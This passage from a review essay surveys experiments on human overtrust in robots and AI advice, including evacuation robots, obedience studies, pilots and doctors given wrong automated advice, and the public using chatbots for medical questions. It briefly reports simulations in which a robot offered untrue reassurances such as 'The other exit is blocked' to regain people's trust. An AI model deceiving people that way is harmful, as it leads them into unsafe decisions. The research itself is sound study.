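Robinette and his colleagues had expected the robot's mistakes to discourage people from following it because this had happened in their computer simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports experiments in which participants steered through a virtual maze and decided before each of two rounds whether to use a guide robot. Some could earn a bonus for speed, while others imagined an emergency that their character would survive only by finding the exit in time. After the robot guided people badly in the first round, the share choosing it fell by 30% in the bonus version and by 50% in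 the emergency version, according to Wagner and colleagues. Many who kept using the robot in the bonus version said they no longer trusted it but thought a poor guide was better than none.

A later simulation varied more of the circumstances. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, recruited 480 people online and gave them 40 seconds to get out of a virtual office. In half the conditions the robot led the person towards an exit ("shepherding"), and in the other half it stood still and pointed to another robot further along ("handoff"). Some participants had earlier watched the robot drive in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. Some saw a crowd running the opposite way. The following rates, each based on about 60 people, were:

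| Robot's method | Earlier mistake | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the way | No | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Stood and pointed | No | 27% | 2% |
| Stood and pointed | Yes | 19% | 3% |

The robot at Georgia Tech also stood and pointed. In the simulation, standing and pointing persuaded about a quarter of people at best, even with no crowd and no earlier mistake. When there was a crowd, nearly nine in ten people followed it. The simulation's two exits were equally far away and equally out of sight, so nobody in it received a dangerous instruction, but the results show that a robot can quickly lose its influence once people have another cue to go by. People evacuating a real office would usually have colleagues around them, whereas the Georgia Tech participants met the robot alone.

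A robot can regain some of that influence through what it tells people. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people were more willing to go against a simulated crowd when the robot explained its directions, even if the robot was prone to error. In another set of simulations, which Wagner describes in his slides, the robot took a roundabout route and then offered an apology, a promise to do better or a claim such as "The other exit is blocked." In one comparison, 23% trusted the robot when the message came right after the mistake, and 70% when it came at the moment of the emergency. This is worrying for systems that give fluent explanations with every answer, because a machine can easily produce a reassuring sentence whether or not it is true.

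Few people outside the Georgia Tech group have tried the experiment with a physical robot. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites only one example. Boukas and colleagues had a robot guide people during a simulated evacuation, and about 12% of them followed it. The set-ups differed, so this is not a failed replication of the 100% found at Georgia Tech, but it is much lower than that result alone would suggest.

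Wagner's group has since moved much of this work into virtual reality. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, explain that staging real crises would be too difficult to organize. The group still holds that people overtrust robots, according to the abstract of Wagner's 2024 talk at the University of Notre Dame, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) treats the matter as less settled, listing whether evacuees will follow a guide robot at all among the questions researchers need to answer.

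*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a 2024 paper by Holbrook, Wagner and others, has the most serious imagined stakes of these studies. Participants saw brief images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy dropped. However, they were unsure of what they had seen, so they could not easily tell when the robot was wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to advice that contradicts something they can plainly see.

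### Odd requests in the home

People have more time to question a robot's request at home than during an evacuation. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants spend time with a home companion robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests.

The robot asked participants to throw a pile of someone's unopened letters into the bin, which was easy to undo because anyone could take them out again. It also asked them to pour orange juice into a potted plant, which was irreversible and might have killed the plant. Another request was to use someone else's laptop with a password the robot supplied. Closing the laptop would end the intrusion, but participants would still know whatever they had seen on the screen.

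Participants who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often as the others did. The kind of request significantly affected compliance, and people were more reluctant when they could not reverse the effects. This gives some reason to think that people would be less likely to follow advice that could cause permanent injury, although harming a stranger's houseplant is very different from risking one's own health.

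*Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a very small replication by Carnegie Mellon University students Kannan, Yu and colleagues, used milder requests. A robot called Fetch brought people three objects and pointed to where each belonged, sometimes wrongly, such as to the fridge for soap. Compliance was again roughly the same whether the robot had worked well or badly. Participants hesitated most over throwing a full bottle of dish soap into the rubbish, which they seem to have seen as irreversible. In the groups with faultier robots, participants often looked to the experimenters for confirmation before a risky step.

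People's willingness to follow a robot's instructions may depend on whether it is in the room. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which participants were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot beside them gave the instruction, but not when it appeared on a video link. Holbrook's missile experiment made the same comparison and found no difference, so the effect may depend on the task.

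Some people follow a robot's suggestion even when it means giving up a sure gain. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, players could see and take a brick of the highest possible value. When the robot indicated a different brick that they could not see, they chose that one in around 30% of cases. The researchers attribute this mainly to overtrust but allow that players may have been kind to the robot, which was easy to do with only a toy brick at stake.

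### Robots in the experimenter's role

A few studies have put the robot in charge, a role that a human researcher held in the evacuation and home experiments. These studies draw on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and urged them to continue when they objected.

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier et al., University of Manitoba, 2013) tested obedience with a tedious task instead of electric shocks. Participants renamed computer files by hand, in batches that grew into the thousands. They could stop whenever they liked, but the experimenter urged them to continue each time they tried. The experimenter was either a man or Nao, a humanoid robot about the height of a toddler. Twelve of 14 people (86%) continued for the full 80 minutes with the man, compared with six of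 13 (46%) with the robot.

Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Warsaw published a similar comparison in 2025, using a tedious file task. They found a narrower gap, with 75% of participants obeying the human and 63% obeying the robot. In both studies more people obeyed the human, but a large share still obeyed the robot. Nobody was in danger, however, and people give up an hour of their time for many reasons.

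In *Obedience to Robot*, a 2023 study by Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, a humanoid robot took the experimenter's role in Milgram's experiment. Participants believed they were giving shocks to another person, and 90% pressed all ten buttons, the same share that Doliński, Grzyb and others found in 2017 with a human experimenter. This appears to be the highest rate of compliance with a plainly harmful instruction in any of the robot experiments. However, the person at risk was someone else, so we can't assume that people are as careless with their own safety.

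### Did participants trust the laboratory?

A robot that gives orders in a university building carries the university's authority. Participants know that a researcher designed the session, that somebody approved it and that psychology experiments do not normally endanger students' lives. If that is why they comply, they are obeying the experimenters, and the results would not apply to a machine that someone uses alone at home.

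The worry long predates these robots. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans found that volunteers would reach into what they had been told was acid. The volunteers said afterwards that they had felt sure the experimenters would protect them, and the experimenters did.

Interviews after the Georgia Tech fire give this objection some support. Wagner and colleagues report that several participants explained the risk away as part of the experiment, while others had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner notes that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although the alarm made them more confused. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers suggested that people might have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to complete the study. The second reason is quite likely, since the researchers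 had told participants at the start that they were testing the robot's guidance.

Wagner and colleagues counter that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. But everyone in the main experiment followed it, so the researchers had no refusers for comparison and could not test whether believing in the fire made people more likely to follow the robot.

Afterwards, 81% of participants indicated that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think participants inferred this trust from what they had just done. Many had looked almost entirely at the robot and had not noticed the exit sign. Someone who sees only one way out has not weighed the robot's advice against an alternative, and arguably has not trusted it either. This could also explain much of the difference in results between the physical experiment and the mazes, where participants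 were asked outright on screen whether they wanted the robot's help.

*The Development of Overtrust*, a paper on the psychology of relying on robots, offers another explanation, which is that people who feel in danger may hand responsibility to the robot. This fits the difference between the real hallway and the simulations, but it fits less well with the low realism scores or with the maze experiments, in which describing the task as an emergency made people 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first round.

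The exploratory groups are more informative than the interviews on this point. All five people who heard an experimenter say that the robot had broken down followed it anyway. If they had been relying on the experimenter's judgment, that remark should have made them less willing to follow the robot. But they may have reasoned that the team had repaired it and now wanted them to use it. The dark room result is also evidence against blanket trust in the laboratory. Only two of six participants went into the room, although someone certain of being safe and keen to complete the study could have walked into it as readily as towards the back exit. Participants in the online simulations were safe but often ignored the robot, so safety alone does not make people compliant.

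Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) examined questionnaires from Milgram's archive and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. If the same holds for robots, laboratory rates overstate how often people would obey when they thought the danger was real. The Carnegie Mellon participants who looked to the experimenters before a risky step seem to have been checking whether the danger was real.

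*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth et al., 2017) addressed the objection by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers parked a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with ten of 14 groups. When the robot carried food and posed as a delivery service, 16 of 21 individuals let it in. According to Wagner, the students had recently received security warnings. In interviews afterwards, 15 participants said they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had helped it inside anyway.

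Those 13 did not know there was an experimenter, so trust in one can't explain what they did. A plausible story also raised compliance among individuals from 19% to 76%, which matters for any machine that can give a reason for its bad advice. But the robot was asking a favour rather than giving advice, and people were interviewed after they had decided, when they may have exaggerated a passing thought. The robot was also on a university campus, where a strange robot is probably somebody's project, and a student who guessed this had some reason to feel safe.

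## Experiments with pilots and doctors given wrong machine advice

Most of the people who followed robots in the laboratory had no training for the situation. Pilots and doctors learn to check one source of information against another, and they can lose their licences over a serious mistake. If expertise protects people from bad machine advice, professionals should follow it less often than the public does.

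### The false engine fire

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested pilots in flight simulators whose computers sometimes gave wrong information. In simulated flights described in Aviation Today (2000), the displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire besides the message on the crew-alerting screen. During the flight the screen showed a false fire message that no other indicator confirmed, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

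In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Judging by those answers, almost none of them would have followed the message, but far more did. This is one of the clearest examples of people's stated intentions differing from their behaviour.

The pilots themselves said the shutdown was the riskier choice. One could still defend it, because an airliner can fly with an engine off and a real fire can destroy the aircraft.

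In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which the researchers called phantom memory. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will believe he checked for one, so he may think he already follows a general reminder to check. Phantom memory is also a reason to be cautious about accident reports, since investigators often have only the survivor's account of what was visible.

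Mosier (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, repeated the work with professional two-person crews and found that having a second pilot did not eliminate the bias or the false memory of the fire. Crews did better on events they considered important, which is reassuring in general, but an engine fire is already among the most important events a crew can face.

Aviation Today mentions another experiment, in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. If the groups were otherwise alike, the equipment accounted for about two-thirds of the shutdowns among the crews that had it.

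### Errors with and without the computer

The best-known figures from this research, including the finding that people obeyed 65% of wrong prompts, come from students. Skitka gave half of 80 undergraduates a monitoring aid for a simplified flying task, while the other half had only the gauges. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it.

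Those who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. People can therefore often follow an aid's wrong advice and still make fewer mistakes in total than they would without it.

Skitka then tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, they obeyed 3.25 of six wrong prompts (54%), and having a partner made no detectable difference. Perhaps each partner left some of the checking to the other. In the first experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid was responsible for the gauges tended to obey more wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect relationship).

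### Prescriptions and heart tracings

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the medical evidence in 2012. They proposed measuring automation bias by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the studies in the review found negative consultation rates of 6% to 11%.

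A pooled estimate from this literature is that wrong advice makes an incorrect decision 26% more likely. Writers often credit it to Goddard's review, though Rosbach and colleagues attribute it to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. The figure is a relative increase in errors, but it is easily mistaken for the share of wrong advice that people follow. If doctors working alone get 20% of cases wrong, a 26% increase raises their error rate to about 25%. If they get 60% wrong, it raises the rate to about 76%.

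One study of electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, comes closer to measuring how often clinicians follow wrong machine advice in ordinary practice. Software that reads the tracings sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients who do not have it. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) summarises the findings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clotting. Both kinds of drug can do harm. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, false alarms led medical students to leave out a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases. The rate may be much lower for electrocardiograms because clinicians can check a tracing by reading it themselves.

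Each scenario in that experiment contained one truly dangerous prescription. Students missed it in 49.1% of cases when they had no software, 8.3% when the software warned them correctly, and 77.8% when it gave no warning. Those who overrode a false alarm often wrote that the drug reference listed no such problem, so they had checked and believed what they found. The other students could have done the same with little effort, because the reference was available from the alert.

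### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate. Each came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them, and 12 of the 40 in the main part were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) and *Augmentation or erosion?* both describe the results. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

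| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right and differed only when it was wrong. In those cases, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

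An AI that is wrong in 30% of cases would be a poor product, and it is hard to say which way the high error rate distorts the result. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists warier than a better system would. On the other hand, the researchers chose which cases the AI got wrong, whereas real systems probably make more of their mistakes on ambiguous images.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the adviser being a machine. In an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label. A radiologist might therefore be misled just as easily by a colleague, although an AI system can give the same wrong advice in far more hospitals than a colleague can.

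### Why a fall in accuracy is not a following rate

The share of inexperienced radiologists who followed the AI could be higher or lower than 60%, although news reports could easily claim that figure based on the fall from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Suppose a share *a* of people would get a case right without the wrong advice, and the advice leads a share *f* of them to abandon the right answer. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls by *a* × *f*, to *a*(1 − *f*). If *f* is 40%, accuracy drops by 36 percentage points on a task that 90% of people would have got right, but by only 12 points on a task that 30% would have got right. People who would have been wrong anyway can also follow the bad advice, but this does not lower accuracy.

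Dividing the drop in accuracy by *a* gives *f*, shown in the last column of the table. Among radiologists who would otherwise have been right, an estimated 75% of the inexperienced and 45% of the very experienced followed the wrong advice. However, *a* should be accuracy without any advice, and the 79.7% used for the inexperienced radiologists comes from cases in which a correct suggestion helped them. If they would have scored 60% alone, the estimate for them drops from 75% to 67%.

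Because BI-RADS has several categories, a radiologist can give a wrong rating without agreeing with the AI. She might, for instance, settle on a rating between the AI's and her own. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in 80.2% of cases, so their ratings matched the AI's in at most that share.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

The mammogram study used fixed suggestions that appeared with every image. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested chatbot advice that doctors were free to ignore. The 44 physicians, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

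In a trial run between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 22 to receive unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The other 22 received the same kind of recommendations, but with deliberate errors in three cases. Both groups could also use conventional reference works. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers.

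The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The preprint reports a statistically adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for physicians' first-ranked diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment (interval 10.0 to 26.6). Because the groups were randomly assigned, the errors very likely caused the difference.

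The 20 hours of training was not enough to protect the participants. All of them had taken the course, so the trial could not test whether it made them less vulnerable. Qazi and other researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

The main score is a poor measure of how many physicians followed the wrong advice. According to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), graders would score physicians on three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and up to three proposed next steps. Physicians could therefore earn points for a sensible test even if they accepted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis, or lose points for listing too few findings even if they rejected it.

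The averages also include three cases with no planted error, and some physicians never saw the errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The accuracy of the first-ranked diagnosis allows a rough estimate of *f*, the rate at which physicians followed the wrong advice they read. If the planted errors affected only half the cases, and physicians read the advice in 70% of those, the unadjusted drop of 14.4 points equals 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.905 × *f*, which makes *f* about 45%. The adjusted difference gives 58%.

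These estimates are probably too high. ChatGPT's correct advice may have helped the comparison group, and physicians who noticed one error may have stopped trusting good advice on other cases. Even so, a fall of 14 points could mean that nearly half of the affected physicians gave up a right answer.

### Counting the doctors who changed their minds

A more direct method is to record each doctor's answer before and after the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answers with extracts from the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answers. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer.

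The assistant made its own mistakes, with none planted by researchers, and the published counts imply that it was wrong in about one decision in eight. Its errors were therefore more realistic than those in the mammogram study or the Pakistani trial.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, they were right at first and the assistant was wrong. They abandoned the right answer in 17 of these, or 35% (95% confidence interval about 22% to 49%).

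The same 17 mistakes make up only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. That percentage is a reasonable measure of how often the assistant misled someone in ordinary use, but it depends heavily on how often the assistant was wrong. The 35% is closer to P(act | hazardous instruction). Rates of negative consultations, such as the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review, are hard to interpret because a study may divide by all consultations or only by those with wrong advice.

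Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The assistant had been wrong in 17 of these cases. In the other six it had been right, so those changes did not come from following its advice.

The citations made a large difference:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
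| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor dropped own answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians rarely gave up a correct answer when no source seemed to support the AI, but when a source seemed to support it, they accepted wrong advice nearly as often as correct advice. This is roughly what one would expect if people cannot tell a well-hidden error from a good answer.

However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive citations. A physician who was already starting to accept the AI's answer may have interpreted the source more generously, so some of the gap between 8% and 65% could reflect doubts the physician already had. The groups are also small, at 23 and 25 decisions. A stronger test would show doctors the same wrong answer and randomly assign which source each one sees.

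### A study in which doctors resisted

Not every study finds that wrong advice harms doctors' performance. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady, but laypeople's fell. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

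If accuracy did not fall, few doctors who knew the right answer can have abandoned it, whereas roughly one in three did in Chanda's study. The most likely explanation is that the doctors in the two studies differed in how well they knew the material. Experienced primary care physicians may know the answer to an ordinary case, but Chanda's questions came from medical question sets on which the physicians scored 71% unaided. A doctor who is unsure has good reason to consider advice, and therefore more reason to accept a plausible mistake.

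Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic, where a doctor has to listen, examine and decide at the same time. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies use static text. In its experiment, the AI made suggestions by voice while the physician was talking to a simulated patient, and the researchers again saw signs of overreliance.

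### What makes professionals more or less likely to follow

Experience usually helps people resist wrong advice from machines. The very experienced radiologists did so better than their juniors, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI more often. But almost every pilot in the simulator shut down a healthy engine. Pilots learn about engines from years of flying, but they also learn that fire warnings are nearly always genuine.

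A machine's past reliability can make people less careful. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias increases when automation is highly accurate, so when a system improves, people may follow a larger share of its remaining errors. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong ones. The students in Skitka's study, by contrast, underestimated their aid's reliability, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong prompts, so knowing that the aid made mistakes was evidently not enough for them to tell which prompts were wrong.

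People also seem to defer more when advice is harder to check, according to the same paper on medical education. This fits the contrast between heart tracings, which a clinician can read again, and dermatology answers with sources that appear to support them. It does not explain why students ignored a drug reference they could open from the alert.

The evidence that workload affects compliance is weak. Lyell and colleagues gave every student simple cases, longer and more complicated cases, and simple cases interrupted by a dose calculation while the student was reading about a drug. Students obeyed false alarms in 69.2% of simple cases, 59.5% of interrupted ones and 64.2% of complex ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the complex cases may not have been much harder, since students working without software made similar numbers of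 omission errors on simple and complex cases. A busy ward could have a stronger effect than one interruption at a computer.

Time pressure may affect how far people shift towards machine advice more than how many people shift. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The experts abandoned correct judgments for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%, and the time limit did not raise this rate. But under the time limit, the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI.

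In tasks like this one, people can follow advice partly. Researchers often measure how far they do so with the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 across all kinds of advice, and 0.54 for general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's first judgment. A doctor who moves only halfway towards a dangerously wrong dose may still injure the patient.

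The effect of time limits may not apply to other jobs. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier experiments also found greater reliance on automation under time pressure, while others found less. In their own data, experts who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, as a factor that affects automation bias. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely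 both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

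## Experiments in which the public uses machines for medical decisions

Most people who ask a machine about their symptoms cannot compare a bad suggestion with what they already know, as a doctor can, because they are asking for the knowledge they would need to check it. In most experiments with the public, participants read about an invented illness, consult a machine or read its answer, and say what they think or would do, so the results are judgments and stated intentions.

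### Voice assistants before chatbots

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore and colleagues (2018) had 54 adults ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant medical questions in a university laboratory. These assistants were much cruder than today's chatbots and often just read out or displayed web content.

Each participant received two medication problems and one emergency to solve with each assistant. The researchers wrote the problems so that a safe answer depended on several facts, such as an allergy and another prescription. Participants read each problem, handed back the description and asked the assistant about it in their own words for up to five minutes. A research assistant then asked what they would do next.

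The team had complete data for 394 tasks. Participants gave up or ran out of time on most of them and named an action in only 168. Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. Across all 394 tasks, 12% ended in a potentially harmful action and 7% in a potentially fatal one.

The choice of denominator changes which assistant looks most dangerous. The numbers of tasks and completions below are calculated from the paper's failure rates.

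| Assistant | Tasks | Completed | Harmful actions | Share of all tasks | Share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 21% | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 16% | 35% |

Siri led to the most harmful actions per question, but when participants did choose an action, those using Google Assistant were more likely to choose a harmful one. Alexa led to few harmful actions, mainly because it rarely gave people anything to act on. Participants also said they were most likely to follow Siri's recommendations, with a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for Google Assistant and 2 for Alexa.

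An internist and a pharmacist rated each action from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death). Bickmore and colleagues told them to consider the worst case, including that the person might repeat the action over time. An action that would kill one person in ten thousand could therefore get the same rating as one that would kill half the people who tried it. The expected number of deaths from the 27 potentially fatal actions would be far lower than 27.

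In one task's scenario, the participant takes OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain and wants to know how many drinks are safe on a night out for a friend's birthday. The safe answer is none, because alcohol and opioids together can stop a person's breathing. One participant described the situation to Siri, which responded by setting an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant wondered aloud whether this meant that drinking was fine until ten and, when asked what they thought, decided that it did. The judges rated this decision as potentially fatal.

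The participant took an irrelevant reply from Siri as an instruction to drink, and others did something similar. One wanted to know whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a blood thinner. Alexa gave a dictionary definition of each and then failed to answer a further question, and the participant concluded that ginseng was probably safe. Another heard Google Assistant read from a website that melatonin always interacts with the sedative Xanax, and decided to take both.

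The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. They blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. Going by their categories, the assistant gave wrong or misleading information in only 12. In the most common pattern (nine cases), the participant left out part of the problem, got a correct answer to the incomplete question and acted on it.

The 29% does not estimate how often people act on a hazardous instruction, because most of the harmful actions did not follow one and the paper does not report how often participants heard one and rejected it. The study also had no group without an assistant, so some participants might have made the same mistakes unaided. Bickmore and colleagues concede that they wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities, and in 2021 the same group tested whether disclaimers help. A current chatbot would be very unlikely to answer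 the OxyContin question with an alarm, but people can still leave out an important fact when they consult any system.

### Willingness to follow good and bad answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people to judge finished answers without conversing with the AI (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024). A revised version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

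The researchers had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted, and doctors had answered, on the website HealthTap. Four physicians then said whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes (3 points), maybe (2) or no (1). Answers with a total of 10 or more counted as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. By this standard, 44% of GPT-3's answers had low accuracy. The researchers chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 written by doctors.

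The 300 participants were split evenly across three experiments. The main results on following advice come from the second, in which 96 people passed the screening. Each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers, imagined being the patient and rated their tendency to follow the advice from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers. These differences were not statistically significant. Participants also judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers to be valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors'.

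An average rating doesn't show what share of people would follow the advice. A mean of 3.85 could come from nearly everyone choosing 4, or from a mix of people who were very willing and people who would refuse. The comparison is more useful because it suggests that inaccuracy made little difference to people's willingness to follow an answer, as one would expect when the errors are hidden. In one example from the paper, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no and explains that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed. Most people could not tell from the wording which answer to believe.

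The selection method doesn't show that the low-accuracy answers were "potentially harmful medical advice", as the paper's abstract describes them. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called possibly accurate scored 9 points and went into the low-accuracy group. Some of these answers may have been incomplete or vague rather than dangerous. According to the abstract, participants would also seek unnecessary medical attention, but their ratings for seeking care again did not differ significantly between low-accuracy AI answers (3.66) and doctors' answers (3.42). A visit to a doctor would often be the best protection against a bad answer.

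Participants may have preferred the AI answers as much for their writing as for their medical content. They found the doctors' replies harder to understand, and the examples of those replies in the paper are terse and full of typing errors.

People may be more cautious when they know that a machine is advising them. In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, but the labels had little effect on most ratings. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of this literature, reports experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those results are also based largely on what people said they would do.

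GPT-3 dates from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and later models make far fewer medical errors. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings should still apply because newer models also make convincing mistakes. This seems plausible for the errors that remain, but the experiment cannot show how common such errors are now.

### Correct advice that people did not use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested conversations with LLMs instead of finished answers and included a control group. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave most of them two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant had the illness. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

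Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for every scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever resources they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

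The models did well at naming conditions and moderately well at choosing what to do when researchers gave them the full scenarios. They did worse when a person asked the questions.

| Model | Right course of action, alone | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

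The people using the models did worse still. They named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* puts the control group's figure at 47%. They chose the right course of action in at most 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

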